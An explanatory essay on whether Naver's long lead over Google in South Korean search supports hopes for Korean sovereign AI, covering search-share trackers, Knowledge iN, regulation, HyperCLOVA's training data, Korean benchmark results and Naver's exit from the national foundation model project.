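# Naver's lead over Google in Korean search as a precedent for Korean sovereign AI

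## What the precedent is said to show

Naver is a South Korean internet company that runs a web portal, a site that combines search with news, mail, communities, shopping and other services. Google took nearly all of web search in most of the world, but Naver has kept the largest share in South Korea, at least on the measure Korean newspapers usually cite. Since 2021 Naver has also built large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its leaders, and some people who want Korea to have its own AI, treat the history of search as a reason to think a Korean model can also withstand competition from American ones.

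Naver began as a project inside Samsung, which Lee Hae-jin turned into an independent company in 1999, according to Gordon (2024) in *The CEO leading 'Korea's Google' in its battle against Big Tech*. By the mid-2000s it had passed Daum, a rival portal, and dominated Korean search. Google had opened a Korean search page in 2000, but its bare design did not catch on, and Google took six years to replace it with a fuller one. When Gordon wrote, Google's revenue was 40 times Naver's. Gordon also places South Korea among a handful of countries where local search engines outperform American ones without government intervention. By contrast, the state pays for part of Korean AI. In August 2025 the government picked Naver as one of five teams to share 200 billion won of support for domestic models (The Korea Times, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*,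 2025).

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it answer questions, summarise and write. Its knowledge depends heavily on what that text contains. Naver's cloud subsidiary gives an example in *HyperCLOVA X*, an entry on the European Commission's Futurium website. When someone asked ChatGPT about the time the fifteenth-century King Sejong threw a MacBook, it made up a story instead of rejecting the question. The example is old and is limited evidence about current models, but it shows what Naver had in mind when it launched HyperCLOVA in 2021 and its successor, HyperCLOVA X, in August 2023.

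The goal is usually called sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build and run AI with its own data, infrastructure and people, but how much has to be domestic is disputed. *'Sovereign AI' Emerging as a Core Driver of AI Technological Innovation*, a July 2024 explainer in The Asia Business Daily, sets a strict standard, requiring a country's own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, free of outside interference. NAVER's *Sovereign AI, a crucial challenge of the AI era* (2024) also starts from national data and infrastructure, but then proposes a looser standard, judging sovereignty by whether the models a country uses reflect its norms and sustain its economy rather than by whether local technology produced them. A foreign model that a Korean firm had adapted thoroughly to Korean law and culture could meet Naver's definition but not the newspaper's. When the government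 put former Naver and LG executives in charge of AI policy in 2025, Jenny Lee's *South Korea bets big on AI sovereignty with industry veterans* (2025) noted that the industry was already divided over what sovereignty entails.

### What the trackers count

Search share is the percentage of search-engine use that a tracker attributes to one engine. Each outside tracker estimates it from the traffic it can observe, because none has data on every search.

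Korean newspapers mostly rely on InternetTrend for search market shares. *AI 검색 확산에도 포털은 네이버 독주…'교차 검증' 수요가 지켰다* (변, 2026) describes it as a web-log analysis site. A web log records a website's visitors and normally shows which search engine sent them. According to *Naver Achieves 63% Search Market Share* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026), InternetTrend's figures show that Naver's share averaged 58.14% in 2024 and 62.86% in 2025, when Google's averaged 29.55%. *'AI 검색' 시대에도 네이버는 왜 강해졌나* (유, 2026) gives Naver's share as 64.28% for the first half of 2026.

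StatCounter, an international tracker, also counts arrivals from search engines, but at a different set of websites. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has more than a million member sites worldwide, and search engines referred 885 million of their 5.3 billion page views in July 2022. Search Endurance's *17 Top Search Engines For 2026 (Ranked By Market Share)*, a marketing blog post that draws on StatCounter, puts Naver at 47.11% in South Korea, ahead of Google but well below InternetTrend's figure. Similarweb's *Search Engines Market Share in Korea, Republic of* (2023) put Google first that June, with 48.79%. Three months later, Naver led by 59% to 31% on the figures that Gordon used.

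Much of this disagreement probably arises because referral counts miss searches that end on Naver's own pages. A site can only record visitors who reach it, and Naver hosts much of what its users look for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Koreans make 60 searches on Naver and 40 on Google. Half of the Naver searches end on a blog, community or shopping page inside Naver, while nine in ten of the Google searches lead to an outside site. The outside sites then record 30 arrivals from Naver and 36 from Google. A referral count would give Google a 55% share, although Naver handled 60% of the searches. The choice of sites can have the opposite effect, since a sample with many Korean shops that advertise on Naver would overstate Naver's share. It is hard to tell which error is larger, so it is safer to say that Naver leads in one tracker's data than that it leads the market.

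Mobile Index, a Korean service, estimates how many people use each smartphone app. It usually reports monthly active users (MAU), the number of people who open an app at least once in a month. Someone who opens Naver's app once to check the weather counts as much as someone who searches there fifty times a day. A person who uses both Naver and ChatGPT counts for both, so one app can gain users without the other losing any. Search share covers only search engines, so it leaves out questions that Koreans put to chatbots instead. Naver's share of search could therefore rise even as people use search engines less.

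### Who makes the comparison

The clearest statements come from Naver. Lee returned as chairman of its board on 26 March 2025 and told reporters that the company would continue to "protect diversity with our proprietary technology", as it had for 25 years against companies like Google (KED Global, *Naver to build sovereign AI, says founder Lee after return*, 2025). According to 매일경제's *Naver founder returns to board, emphasizes firm's role in AI era*, Lee also said that day that Naver had come through the shift to mobile phones and would turn AI into an opportunity too. He added that it would be sad if the whole world relied on one or two search engines and AI services. A year earlier, Choi Soo-yeon, chief executive since 2022, had told Gordon that Naver was perhaps "the only company in the world that has survived competition against Google and Amazon".

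These remarks cite Naver's survival but give no reason to expect it to continue. Lee gave one in June 2025, in a Silicon Valley talk that Naver published on its website. Lee said that early search engines competed on their algorithms, but the algorithms became similar and data came to make the difference. Naver had gathered Korean data by getting its users to write it, on blogs, in online communities and on Knowledge iN, a service where users answer each other's questions. Lee expects language models to reach a similar level too, and data to make the difference again. In *Naver Chairman Lee Haejin*, The Asia Business Daily's report on the same event, Lee calls search results built on this material Naver's "way of survival" against Google.

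Lee also conceded in the talk that Naver lacked the investment and staff of its American and Chinese rivals and would find it hard to surpass their general-purpose models soon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Haejin*. Naver was betting on specialised AI, above all for shopping, where it holds data on what people buy. So even Lee, who had the most reason to press the analogy and gave the fullest version of it, did not promise that Naver would match the leading American models.

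Choi told a business forum, according to a summary on Naver's website, that a search engine shows many results and lets the user choose, whereas an AI service usually gives one answer. She sees this as a reason to want many models, each suited to its own culture. It is also a reason for caution about the analogy with search, because a Korean who compares ten links may use both Naver and Google, while a single answer leaves less room for a second supplier.

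Outside the company, Yonsei University professor Kim Gyeong-oe (김경외) argues in a July 2026 Electronic Times column, 전자신문's *[ET단상] 검색 엔진을 통해 배우는 AI 시대 국가 전략* (2026), that people ask AI for quick answers but go back to search engines to check sources and make important decisions. Kim concludes that a national strategy should protect Korea's existing data and search services as well as foster generative AI. Kim warns that if domestic search weakened and data flowed to a few global platforms, Koreans could lose control over how information is gathered, distributed and verified. Kim uses the precedent differently from Lee, treating search as an asset to defend, and the argument does not need the claim that success in search predicts success in AI.

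Few officials seem to make the comparison. The one most likely to is Ha Jung-woo, who ran AI at Naver until June 2025, when President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha as the first presidential chief adviser on AI. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit* (2025) called Ha the country's most vocal advocate of sovereign AI. Yet in July 2026, after leaving that post, Ha named memory chips and manufacturers' data as Korea's strengths, according to 조 (2026), in *하정우 "AI, 핵무기처럼 전략자산화...韓 메모리 반도체, 강력한 카드*. In September, as the new vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, Ha said that sovereign AI covers everything from the power supply to the use of AI, and that a model that knows Korean well is only part of it, according to 최 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다*. Ha added that Korea should build what it can and fill the gaps with foreign partners on its own initiative.

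Six days later Ha came closer to Lee's reasoning. *정부 지원 없이 돌아가야"…하정우 부위원장이 밝힌 'K-AI 자립' 구상* (김, 2026) sets out his plan. The government would help Korean AI services find their first users, data from that use would improve the services, and better services would attract more users, until people paid 2,000 or 3,000 won a month and public support could end. This loop resembles Lee's account of how search worked, but Ha did not cite search to support it.

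Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a former head of AI research at LG, argues mainly from the danger of dependence. In July 2026 Bae asked whether Koreans could go on using foreign AI if the service stopped suddenly or its price rose twentyfold or a hundredfold. *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과"* (서, 2026) reports that Bae's encouraging example was Kimi K3, a low-cost model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. DigitalToday reported that in March Bae had called for a Korean version of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. These are arguments for sovereign AI in general and don't depend on Naver's lead over Google. The Asia Business Daily's 2024 explainer drew the reverse lesson from Naver, describing its search as overshadowed by Google and concluding that AI sovereignty was therefore urgent.

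Naver has a financial interest in the comparison. While still at the company, Ha said that Naver was promoting sovereign AI "as a business model" and had won contracts from countries worried about dependence on the superpowers, according to MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024). Naver offers HyperCLOVA X to governments that lack the means to build a model, and Lee mentioned projects in Thailand and Saudi Arabia in the June 2025 talk. A record of holding off Google is useful in such sales. Lee's explanation of that record also credits an asset that Naver owns, so it needs checking against other accounts, though Naver's interest does not make the comparison false.

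### The argument in steps

Put together from Lee's and Choi's statements, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Naver won against Google in Korean search.
2. It won because of certain advantages, chiefly Korean-language data that its own users wrote.
3. The same advantages matter in AI.
4. So a Korean model can hold its home market.

The first premise is true by InternetTrend's count but doubtful by some others. The second is a causal claim that market share alone cannot establish, since an early start, a front page that suited Korean users or Google's slow response might have mattered as much as the data. The third depends on Lee's forecast that models will converge. Until they do, a better model may matter more than a better store of Korean text. Even if all three premises hold, the fourth step also requires the advantages to be large enough to outweigh the shortage of money and staff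 that Lee concedes.

People also draw at least three different conclusions from the argument. One is that Korea can build capable models. Another is that Koreans will use them, which is closest to the search record because search share measures use. The third is that the country will become less dependent on foreign companies. None of these guarantees the others. Korean engineers could build an excellent model that few Koreans use. Naver could keep its users by putting a foreign model behind its search box, which would preserve domestic use but do little for independence. And a Korean model with millions of Korean users may still run on imported processors. The Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Lee Hae-jin* reports that when a reporter asked Lee in March 2025 about working with big technology companies, he named Nvidia as a partner. Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips on which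 most developers train their models.

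## How Naver kept its lead over Google in search

When Naver opened in 1999, Yahoo and Daum already had large Korean audiences, and for about three years Naver was only the third or fourth most visited portal, according to *Transforming an Online Portal Site into a Playground for Netizen* (Chae and Lee, 2005). This case study relies on interviews with Naver's executives and partly on company figures, so it may give management too much credit. It also cites Ranky, a Korean web traffic firm, which counted 4.51 million people using Naver's search engine in the third week of June 2003, against 2.97 million for Yahoo's and 2.38 million for Daum's. Daum's site as a whole still had more visitors than Naver's.

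Google was hardly a contender in that race. The table compares the two companies over the next ten years. Both 2006 counts come from Associated Press' *Google Fails to Make Inroads in S. Korea* (2006). The later figures come from *Crowd's wisdom helps South Korean search engine beat Google and Yahoo* (2007), Mail & Guardian's *Naver's grassroots pundits never short of an answer* (2008) and Youkyung Lee's *SKorea clears Google after 2-year Android probe* (2013).

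| Date | Who counted | Naver | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | KoreanClick (visitors) | nearly 80% | 10.8% |
| March 2006 | WebSideStory (referrals) | 58.4% | about 17% |
| Mid-2007 | KoreanClick (searches) | over 77% | 1.7% |
| May 2008 | An unnamed research firm | 76% | under 3% |
| July 2013 | Korea Fair Trade Commission | about 70% | about 10% |

KoreanClick's figures for 2006 overlap because one person can use several search engines. Daum had 48% and Yahoo 32% in the same count. Google's apparent fall to 1.7% a year later is therefore probably due to a change in what was measured rather than a real drop in use.

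### Answers that Google did not have

The Korean web was very small when the portals opened. It had 8,045 addresses ending in .kr in December 1997 and 26,166 a year later, while the number of internet users passed 10 million in 1999, according to Kim Kyung-Pil's *The rise and development of the platform economy in South Korea* (2022). Much of what Koreans wrote online was in "cafés", communities that only registered members could read, so crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for search engines, could not reach it. Lee Hae-jin concluded that Naver had to create information as well as collect it, and told the staff to find ways to draw on what people knew.

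Naver opened Knowledge iN, where users answer each other's questions, in October 2002. *Crowd's wisdom* describes one exchange there. Park Hye Ran, a 15-year-old, asked for the shortest route from a bus terminal in Busan to a fish market. Cho In Joon, who sold lottery tickets from a kiosk in the city, explained where to change trains, which exit to take and how long the walk was, and attached a map. Park gave the answer five stars. Naver kept the exchange in its own database, and anyone who later searched Naver for that route could find Cho's directions alongside news stories and web pages.

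Google could not return the same page unless its crawler had been able to fetch it, and the Korean portals did not share their question-and-answer databases with Google or with each other. Google's engine gives more weight to pages that many others link to, but better ranking does not help with a page that is missing from the index. Google might have found the directions on some other site, though few people would build a web page about the walk from a Busan station to a fish market.

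The barrier was not complete. ClickZ's *Naver*, a trade column, describes a Google Korea results page that included material from inside Naver and Daum. Another column, ClickZ's *Why Google Is Not Popular in Korea*, says most webmasters neglected Google's crawler, and rejects the idea that Korean sites blocked foreign search engines on purpose. It is hard to tell how much Google lost to deliberate closure and how much to neglect.

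Naver used points to encourage people to write without pay. Users earned 100 points for registering, five for logging in each day and one for an answer. Those who asked a question earned ten for choosing the best reply, but lost 20 if they did not choose one within two weeks. Naver also put frequent contributors in a hall of fame. *Questions in, knowledge in?* (2009) analysed 2.6 million question-and-answer pairs, drew on interviews with 26 users, and found altruism and learning among users' motives. By mid-2007 users were posting about 44,000 questions and 110,000 answers a day, and the database had 70 million entries.

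Naver's other material came from blogs, communities and news publishers. A 2007 post on the blog Web 2.0 Asia stresses Naver's contracts with news organisations and a button that let bloggers copy someone else's post to their own blog with one click. Because of these copies, the size of Naver's collection overstates how much original writing it held.

The timing supports the view that Knowledge iN mattered. Naver moved into first place by monthly page views three months after the service's launch, according to Chae and Lee. In Kim Tae-gyu (2007), *'Republic of Naver' Builds Up*, KoreanClick's chief executive, Yoo Do-hyun, credited the service with all of Naver's success. But Naver was changing in other ways. Its 2000 merger with Hangame, an online game company with 9.8 million members, gave it a steady income, and it added blogs and communities in 2003. Ranky counted only 1.43 million users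 of Knowledge iN in June 2003, less than a third of the number who used Naver's search engine, although others would have seen its answers in ordinary search results.

Services like Knowledge iN did much less for other companies. An older Korean question-and-answer site, DBDIC, had enthusiastic users from 1999 but never became popular. Choi Mi-jung, who led Naver's search team, thought this was because DBDIC wasn't part of a search engine, where people with a question went first. Yahoo Korea started its own version after Naver's, and it became the basis for Yahoo Answers in the United States. But Google kept gaining share there, according to the economics paper *Inferior search engine's optimal choice*. English speakers already had plenty of pages to read, so users' answers probably added less. Knowledge iN seems to have worked because the Korean web had little content and because Naver already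 had a search engine in which to show the answers.

### A full page against a bare one

Naver's front page was a full portal, while Google's Korean page had little more than a search box. Fast broadband let Naver's crowded page load quickly. Since August 2000, Naver had also grouped its search results into blogs, images, communities and websites. A 24-year-old student in Seoul told the Associated Press that he preferred Naver because it organised its results by category, and that he found Google's results too limited.

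The difference in design was real, but other evidence suggests that it was not decisive. Yahoo Korea also ran a full portal and had once led the market, yet by 2007 it handled only 4.4% of searches. Google also adopted a richer page, in 2006 according to Gordon or on 30 May 2007 according to *Crowd's wisdom*, but its share was still below 3% in February 2009 (The Economist, 2009). If the bare page had been the main obstacle, Google should have gained more after replacing it. The change may have come too late, though, after people had settled on Naver.

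### Handling Korean

Korean attaches particles to nouns, so "from Busan" and "to Busan" are each written as one word with a different ending. A search engine that matches only whole words will miss pages that use the other form. Naver built its engine for Korean, which plausibly gave it better results in the early years.

However, the evidence that this won users is weak. Choi Mi-jung told Chae and Lee that the team planning Knowledge iN "did not worry about the technology" and needed more data. Wayne Lee, an analyst at Woori Investment and Securities, similarly said in 2007 that Google had too little Korean text to search, however powerful its engine was. Web 2.0 Asia reported that Naver supplemented its software with staff who picked results by hand for popular subjects, such as a football match between Korea and Japan, but that a search for something obscure, such as the programming tool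 Ruby on Rails, turned up little.

Naver's focus on Korean also had a drawback. Korea Information Society's *검색--Language, Culture and Web Searching in Korea* (2008) notes that Naver's search left out material in other languages. That mattered more to a student or an engineer who needed foreign sources than to someone looking for a restaurant in Seoul.

### Habit and linked services

A survey by the Korea Federation of Advertising Associations found that 52.7% of internet users had Naver as their browser's start page in 2006, up from 36% in 2005. Among people in their twenties, the share was 63.5%. Many Koreans therefore saw Naver's search box before they decided to search for anything. One office worker who had tried other portals and returned to Naver told Kim Tae-gyu, "I can't figure out why I stick to Naver so much."

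People came to Naver every day for news and stayed for its communities, e-mail and online comics. Maps and shopping later gave them more reasons to start there, and Naver Pay, a payment service that opened in June 2015 with about 53,000 shops, let them complete purchases. But Naver had already led in search for 12 years by then, so the payment service could have helped it keep users but not take the lead.

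How much habit contributed is hard to measure, since people also come back to a service because it is good. Korean users do seem willing to leave when they have a reason, and Naver gained from its rivals' mistakes as well as from its own users' loyalty. According to Kim Kyung-Pil, the community site Freechal and Daum (called Kakao in Kim's account, after the company it later became part of) both lost ground quickly after they started charging for services that had been free.

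### Smartphones

Smartphones let Google reach users without being their start page. Korea had 800,000 smartphones in December 2009 and more than 10 million by March 2011, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *2 Korean Search Engines File A Complaint Against Google* (2011). About two-thirds of those sold in 2010 ran Google's Android, which came with Google as the default search engine. In April 2011 Daum and NHN, which then ran Naver, complained to the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator. NHN said preinstallation made it "virtually impossible to switch". Google replied that phone companies were free to choose which apps to include.

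The Commission cleared Google in July 2013, finding that the default had little effect on the market and that consumers could easily download other search apps. An official quoted in The Next Web's *Google cleared of unfairly using Android to aid its search business* (2013) said that Google's share had stayed at about 10% before and after it pushed for preinstallation. That is hard to reconcile with earlier reports. In 2011 Daum's spokesman put Google at 1 to 2% of searches on computers, and Youkyung Lee wrote that smartphones had helped Google improve on a once negligible presence. The Commission may have compared shares on phones only, which would hide any gain from people moving from computers to phones.

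Google's larger gains came later. InternetTrend put Naver's share at about 61% in 2022, well below the 70% or more of the early 2010s, though the figures come from different counts. Preinstallation probably contributed, and a better Google service and a larger Korean web may have too. During the 2010s many Koreans, especially younger ones, also began looking things up on YouTube, which Google owns. They often went there instead of Naver to learn how to fix a tap or decide whether to buy a certain phone. Search share also leaves out YouTube, so it probably understates how much Naver lost.

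### Did Naver win without the government's help?

South Korea never blocked Google, and in that sense Gordon is right that the government did not intervene, but the state did a lot to create the market. It subsidised broadband, taught people to use computers and invested public money in new companies, supplying 30% of all Korean venture capital by 2001, according to Kim Kyung-Pil. It also promoted KOSDAQ, the stock market for young companies where Naver listed in 2002. Broadband also helped Yahoo and Google, but the funding mainly favoured Korean firms. Kim does not trace any public money to Naver, so the study supports only a general claim about the conditions in which Naver grew.

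Limits on map data helped Naver more directly. *20년 만에 지도 반출⋯구글, 韓 서비스 강화 추진* (정, 2026) reports that Google asked to export detailed maps in 2007, 2016 and 2025, and that the government withheld permission until 27 February 2026 because the maps could expose military sites. Google had to use 1:25,000 maps but wanted 1:5,000 maps, on which a centimetre represents 50 metres. It said it needed the more detailed maps for walking directions and precise navigation. Critics answered that the coarser maps were good enough.

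The approval requires Google to process sensitive data on a Korean partner's servers before any of it leaves the country. Google has also removed coordinates for Korean territory from Google Maps and Google Earth, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea says Google has removed Korean coordinates from maps* (2026). The Korea Times' *Google complies with Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data* (2026) reports that the government confirmed in November that Google had met the security requirements. Exports should begin in early 2027.

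These rules cannot explain how Naver took the lead, because it already handled over 77% of searches in the year of Google's first request. They may well have helped Naver later, once people used phones to find shops and routes. For nearly 20 years, Naver could offer detailed maps of Korea that Google could not match.

Other rules worked against Naver. The Asia Business Daily's *It's Hard to Compete with Google* reports that Korean companies had to ask separately for required and optional personal data, while Google and Facebook got broad consent with one click. As a result, Korean companies collected less data. Han Seong-sook, then Naver's chief executive, asked the government to enforce the same rules for everyone.

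The Fair Trade Commission took action against both companies. According to Korea Information Society's *Naver, Korea's "Walled Garden" and Economic Democracy* (2013), it was investigating NHN in 2013 as part of a government campaign to protect small firms. One complaint was that Naver favoured its own pages. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2013) describes a search for "lung cancer" that showed Naver's encyclopedia first, then hospital advertisements. The case was settled in 2014. In 2020 the Commission fined Naver about 27 billion won for adjusting its shopping and video search to favour its own services, a decision Naver challenged in court.

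Google faced a second Android investigation in 2016, when officials inspected its Korean headquarters, according to Fortune (2016). The investigation ended in 2021 with a fine of about 207 billion won for stopping phone makers from using modified versions of Android. By then Naver had led Korean search for 18 years, so its lead cannot have come from the fine. Together, the Commission's decisions do not look like a policy of protecting Naver.

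### Local companies that lost

Explanations that look only at Naver are likely to overstate its advantages, because other companies had many of the same advantages and lost. Empas, another Korean portal, was the country's second largest in 2000 and 2001. It had its own search engine and question-and-answer service, but by late 2005 it was fifth. Both companies were Korean, so language and culture cannot explain why Naver won.

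Cyworld is a closer parallel, because it lost to a foreign company. It was a Korean social network where people decorated personal pages and linked them to their friends' pages. In 2007, Web 2.0 Asia named Cyworld and Naver News as the sites where Koreans spent the most time online. Cyworld had an early start, content written in Korean by its users, and an established network of friends, but in the early 2010s its users still moved to Facebook and to services built for phones.

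Like Naver, Seznam in Czechia was a local portal with news, e-mail, maps and a search engine made for the local language. It led the Czech market for years, but Google overtook it in the 2010s. South Korea has about five times as many people as Czechia, so Naver could earn more from advertising to pay for its search engine and other services, which may partly explain why it kept its lead. Naver also faced a weaker Google at the start. Still, Seznam's decline makes it hard to argue that a local language and a popular portal are enough to keep a lead over Google.

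Naver's record abroad suggests that its success depended on Korean conditions. Kim Kyung-Pil wrote that Naver's and Kakao's businesses had failed in the global market, except for the messaging app LINE in Japan.

Yahoo Japan, by contrast, agreed in 2010 to replace its American namesake's search engine with Google's. It was the country's leading portal, and its users had little reason to notice the change, since the front page, news and shopping stayed the same. In 2024 Gordon could still describe it as the most popular website in Japan, but it had kept that position while relying on Google's search technology.

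## Whether the search advantages help to build models

Naver trained its first large language model, HyperCLOVA (2021), largely on the kinds of text that its portal had gathered. It collected 562 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) and trained the model on a random sample of them. According to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, blogs made up 49% of the collected text, online communities 15%, news 13%, comments 7% and Knowledge iN 5%. Korean Wikipedia, which anyone can download, made up 0.04%. The text came from both Naver's services and outside sources, but the paper does not give the proportions.

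Naver's search business also helped it select training text. Where a Knowledge iN question had several answers, the team kept only those that the asker had chosen or that certified experts, such as doctors, had written. It dropped even a chosen answer if the author had a low reputation score. Naver had introduced these ratings almost 20 years earlier to get people to write for free.

Naver also built its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The standard method at the time, which suited English, could break a single Korean syllable into three pieces. Naver's tokenizer first separated nouns from their particles, so that "from Busan" became "Busan" and "from". In a small version of the model, Naver's method raised the share of exact answers on a Korean reading test from 51% to 55% but made translation from Korean into English slightly worse.

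Naver had the most to gain from Korean text, but it decided that a good model also needed a lot of other material. About 97% of HyperCLOVA's training text was Korean, and its largest version scored 10 on a standard measure of Korean-to-English translation, compared with 40 for an ordinary translation system. Kim and colleagues suspected that the model had seen too little English. For HyperCLOVA X, Naver cut the Korean share to about a third and divided the rest between computer code and other languages, mostly English, according to NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024).

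### Korean knowledge, then and now

The best evidence that Naver's data helped is *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, February 2024), which tested 27 models on 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams in 45 fields. Some of the researchers worked for Naver. GPT-4 answered 60% correctly, Naver's HyperCLOVA X 53%, Google's Gemini Pro 50% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 42%. Guessing would have scored 25%.

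Naver announced the result under the title *HyperCLOVA X Outperforms Global AI Leaders in KMMLU Assessment* (2024), but its data had given the model only a narrow advantage. HyperCLOVA X outscored Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5-Turbo on average, but it beat GPT-4 only on the questions that required Korea-specific knowledge, about a fifth of the total. In Korean history, for example, it scored 44% against GPT-4's 35%.

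Recent comparisons look much worse for Korean models. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find obscure facts on the Korean web. One of its 300 questions asks for the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection by a poet whose work appeared in a 2018 mock university entrance exam. Every model used the same search service, from the American company Perplexity, and could make up to ten searches per question.

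| Model | Developer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 30.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Alibaba | 12.0% |
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 10.3% |
| A.X 4.0 | SK Telecom | 5.3% |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think | Naver | 2.3% |

Naver's model is small, but Google's Gemma is about the same size and got ten times as many answers right. Poor Korean may not be the reason for the gap, since some models gave up early or failed to issue usable search commands. The test also doesn't show how Naver's model would do with Naver's own search engine, the combination the company sells.

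*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to separating knowledge from reasoning. It used GPT-5.5 to write harder versions of Korean exam questions that still required the same knowledge. On the 209 hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 82%. LG's K-EXAONE scored 46%, SK Telecom's A.X K1 37% and Upstage's Solar Open 28%. *KLEAR* did not include a Naver model.

These figures exaggerate the gap. The researchers picked exam questions that at least two of the three Korean models got wrong, and those models dated from January, before their American rivals came out. The three Korean models averaged about 74% on the full set of 7,340 questions.

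The type of error matters more for Naver's case. As the questions became harder, the share of the Korean models' errors caused by misapplying knowledge, rather than lacking it, rose from 37% to 77%. More Korean blog posts would probably do little to reduce such errors. The same researchers found that 61% of the original exam questions needed only recall, so older Korean tests may have favoured models trained on a lot of Korean text.

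Korean developers have also improved since January. Upstage, a start-up, reports in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that its July model averaged 85.4 on nine Korean tests, against 84.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 80.8 for GPT-5.4 mini. Upstage ran the tests itself and designed three of them. On the six public tests alone, the averages are 83.9, 83.6 and 83.0, close to a tie. The results support the claim that a Korean company can match foreign models of similar size in Korean, but not that it can match the best, because the comparison left out the strongest American models.

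### Why closed pages protect a model less

Google could not show pages that its crawler had never fetched, but a language model does not need any particular page to learn Korean. It can learn the grammar from whatever Korean text its developer can get, and much of what it learns about chemistry or accounting in English carries over to Korean.

Son and colleagues found signs in 2024 that training on more Korean text does not guarantee a better model. Llama 2, from the American company Meta, was trained on about 1.2 billion Korean tokens, or 0.06% of its training text. Polyglot-Ko, an open model trained only on Korean, used at least 167 billion tokens. Yet on KMMLU, a Korean-language benchmark, the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (or weights, the numbers that training adjusts) scored 31%, and the Polyglot-Ko model of nearly the same size scored 29%. Both scores are poor. Larger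 models trained mostly on English and Chinese did far better, with Alibaba's Qwen-72B reaching 51%.

To build Solar Open 2, Upstage evidently did not need as many Korean posts as a portal holds, either. More than 80% of the model's training text was English, and 60% of the text was synthetic, meaning generated by software. Upstage does credit its choice of Korean data for part of the model's strength in Korean.

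User posts may not be the most useful Korean text for answering expert questions. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) credits its model's KMMLU score largely to academic papers, research reports and patents, which the developers added to the usual blogs and news.

Foreign companies have also been catching up in handling Korean. In 2024, NAVER Cloud found that GPT-4 needed 2.1 times as many tokens as HyperCLOVA X for the same Korean text, which made each answer slower and more expensive to produce. By 2026, the best foreign tokenizer that Upstage tested needed only about 24% more tokens than Upstage's own on general Korean text. The two companies used different texts, so the comparison is rough.

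Naver's closed pages still keep competitors from getting facts that appear nowhere else, such as Cho In Joon's directions to the Busan fish market and recent restaurant reviews. A model usually has to look up such facts when someone asks, so for these Naver's collection is more useful for search than for training.

Naver's right to train on its collection is not settled either. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the company had gathered text from users and partners legally. In January 2025 the broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS sued Naver, alleging that it had used their news to train its models without permission. Permission to show an article on a portal does not obviously include permission to train on it. The same doubt applies to answers that people posted on Knowledge iN long before language models existed. If publishers won, Naver would have to pay for part of the collection its leaders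 describe as an asset it already has.

### What training costs

Google could not easily buy the Korean pages its search engine lacked. Money is more useful in AI, because it pays for processors, researchers and synthetic text. Son and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power generally scored higher on their Korean exam questions.

Gordon put Google's revenue at 40 times Naver's in 2024. If Naver spent a fifth of its revenue on AI, Google could match that with 0.5% of its own (20% divided by 40). Naver can narrow the gap by building smaller models or concentrating on shopping, as Lee proposes, but it can't outspend Google on general-purpose models.

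Naver's early lead within Korea has also shrunk. A common estimate is that training a model takes six operations per parameter per token. The largest HyperCLOVA had 82 billion parameters and was trained on up to 300 billion tokens, which required about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Solar Open 2 uses 15 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which required about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A start-up with government support therefore used roughly seven times as much computing in 2026 as Naver had used five years earlier.

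Naver is looking for partners to help it expand. According to Naver, Lee and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a partnership in June 2026 to build gigawatt-scale data centres. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In July Naver made a data-centre deal with Nvidia and Brookfield, a Canadian investment company. It has also joined the coalition around Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models.

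### The government's competition

The Independent AI Foundation Model Project was meant to give Korean developers some of the computing and data they could not afford alone. It aimed for models with 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. The science ministry lent processors to the project's five teams and planned to reduce the number of teams to two by the end of 2026.

The first evaluation, in January 2026, allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert judgement and 25 to user ratings, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, while 49 users, including start-up founders, tried services built on the models. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points; the average was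 79.7.

Naver Cloud passed the benchmark stage, but the ministry removed it for lack of originality. Its entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, could read images as well as text, using an encoder that turns images into numbers a language model can process. Naver had taken the encoder and its trained weights from Qwen, Alibaba's Chinese model. Less than three weeks earlier, Naver had announced its models for the project as part of a strategy "built from the ground up".

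The ministry's vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said a team could use an existing open-source design if it wiped the weights and retrained the component on its own data. Naver answered that it already had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was a minor part of the model. The ministry disregarded this explanation because Naver had submitted it after the evaluation began. Naver accepted the decision and did not apply for the place that the ministry then reopened.

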